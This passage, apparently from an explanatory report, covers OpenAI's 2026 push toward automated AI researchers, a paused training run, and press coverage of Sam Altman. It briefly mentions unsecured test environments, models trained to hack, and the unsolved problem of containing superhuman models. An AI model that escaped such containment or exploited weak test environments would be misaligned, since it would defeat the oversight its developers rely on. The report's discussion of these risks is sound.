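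OpenAI also did not give up on automating its own research. In the week of Altman's July remarks, it rehired Lilian Weng, a former vice-president of research and safety, to work on using AI to speed up the design and training of its successors, Nolan reported. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern and was still aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Lehane wrote that OpenAI should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it could do so safely, and wanted automated researchers to work under human supervision. This put a condition on how OpenAI would reach its target but did not change the date.

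In July, Altman had said that OpenAI had to work out how to secure its test environments. That problem was still open in October, two months after the large training run had restarted. The summary of the October podcast describes containing superhuman models as an "unsolved safety dilemma". When Collison asked whether training models to hack had been a mistake, Altman replied that the industry had not explained well why the benefits of AI were worth the risks.

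### How the press now described Altman

After August, few reporters presented Altman as merely thinking a slowdown was possible. Time's August headline described OpenAI as "slowing down", and The Next Web's September headline described Altman as backing Amodei's call to "slow down". Bloomberg used Altman's own word, "pacing", in quotation marks.

People still disagreed about Altman's motives. The Deep View called OpenAI's partial pause commendable and also "good PR". The pause did not satisfy everyone, as Semafor's technology editor published a column headlined *OpenAI needs to hit pause* the day after OpenAI announced it (Albergotti, 2026).

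Futurism, an often mocking technology site, changed its tone during the autumn. In August it reported the pause as alarming news, under the headline *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). By December its writer Frank Landymore was joking that somebody ought to do something about the progress that so worried Altman. The joke had a point, because OpenAI had shown in August that it could stop a training run without anyone's permission.
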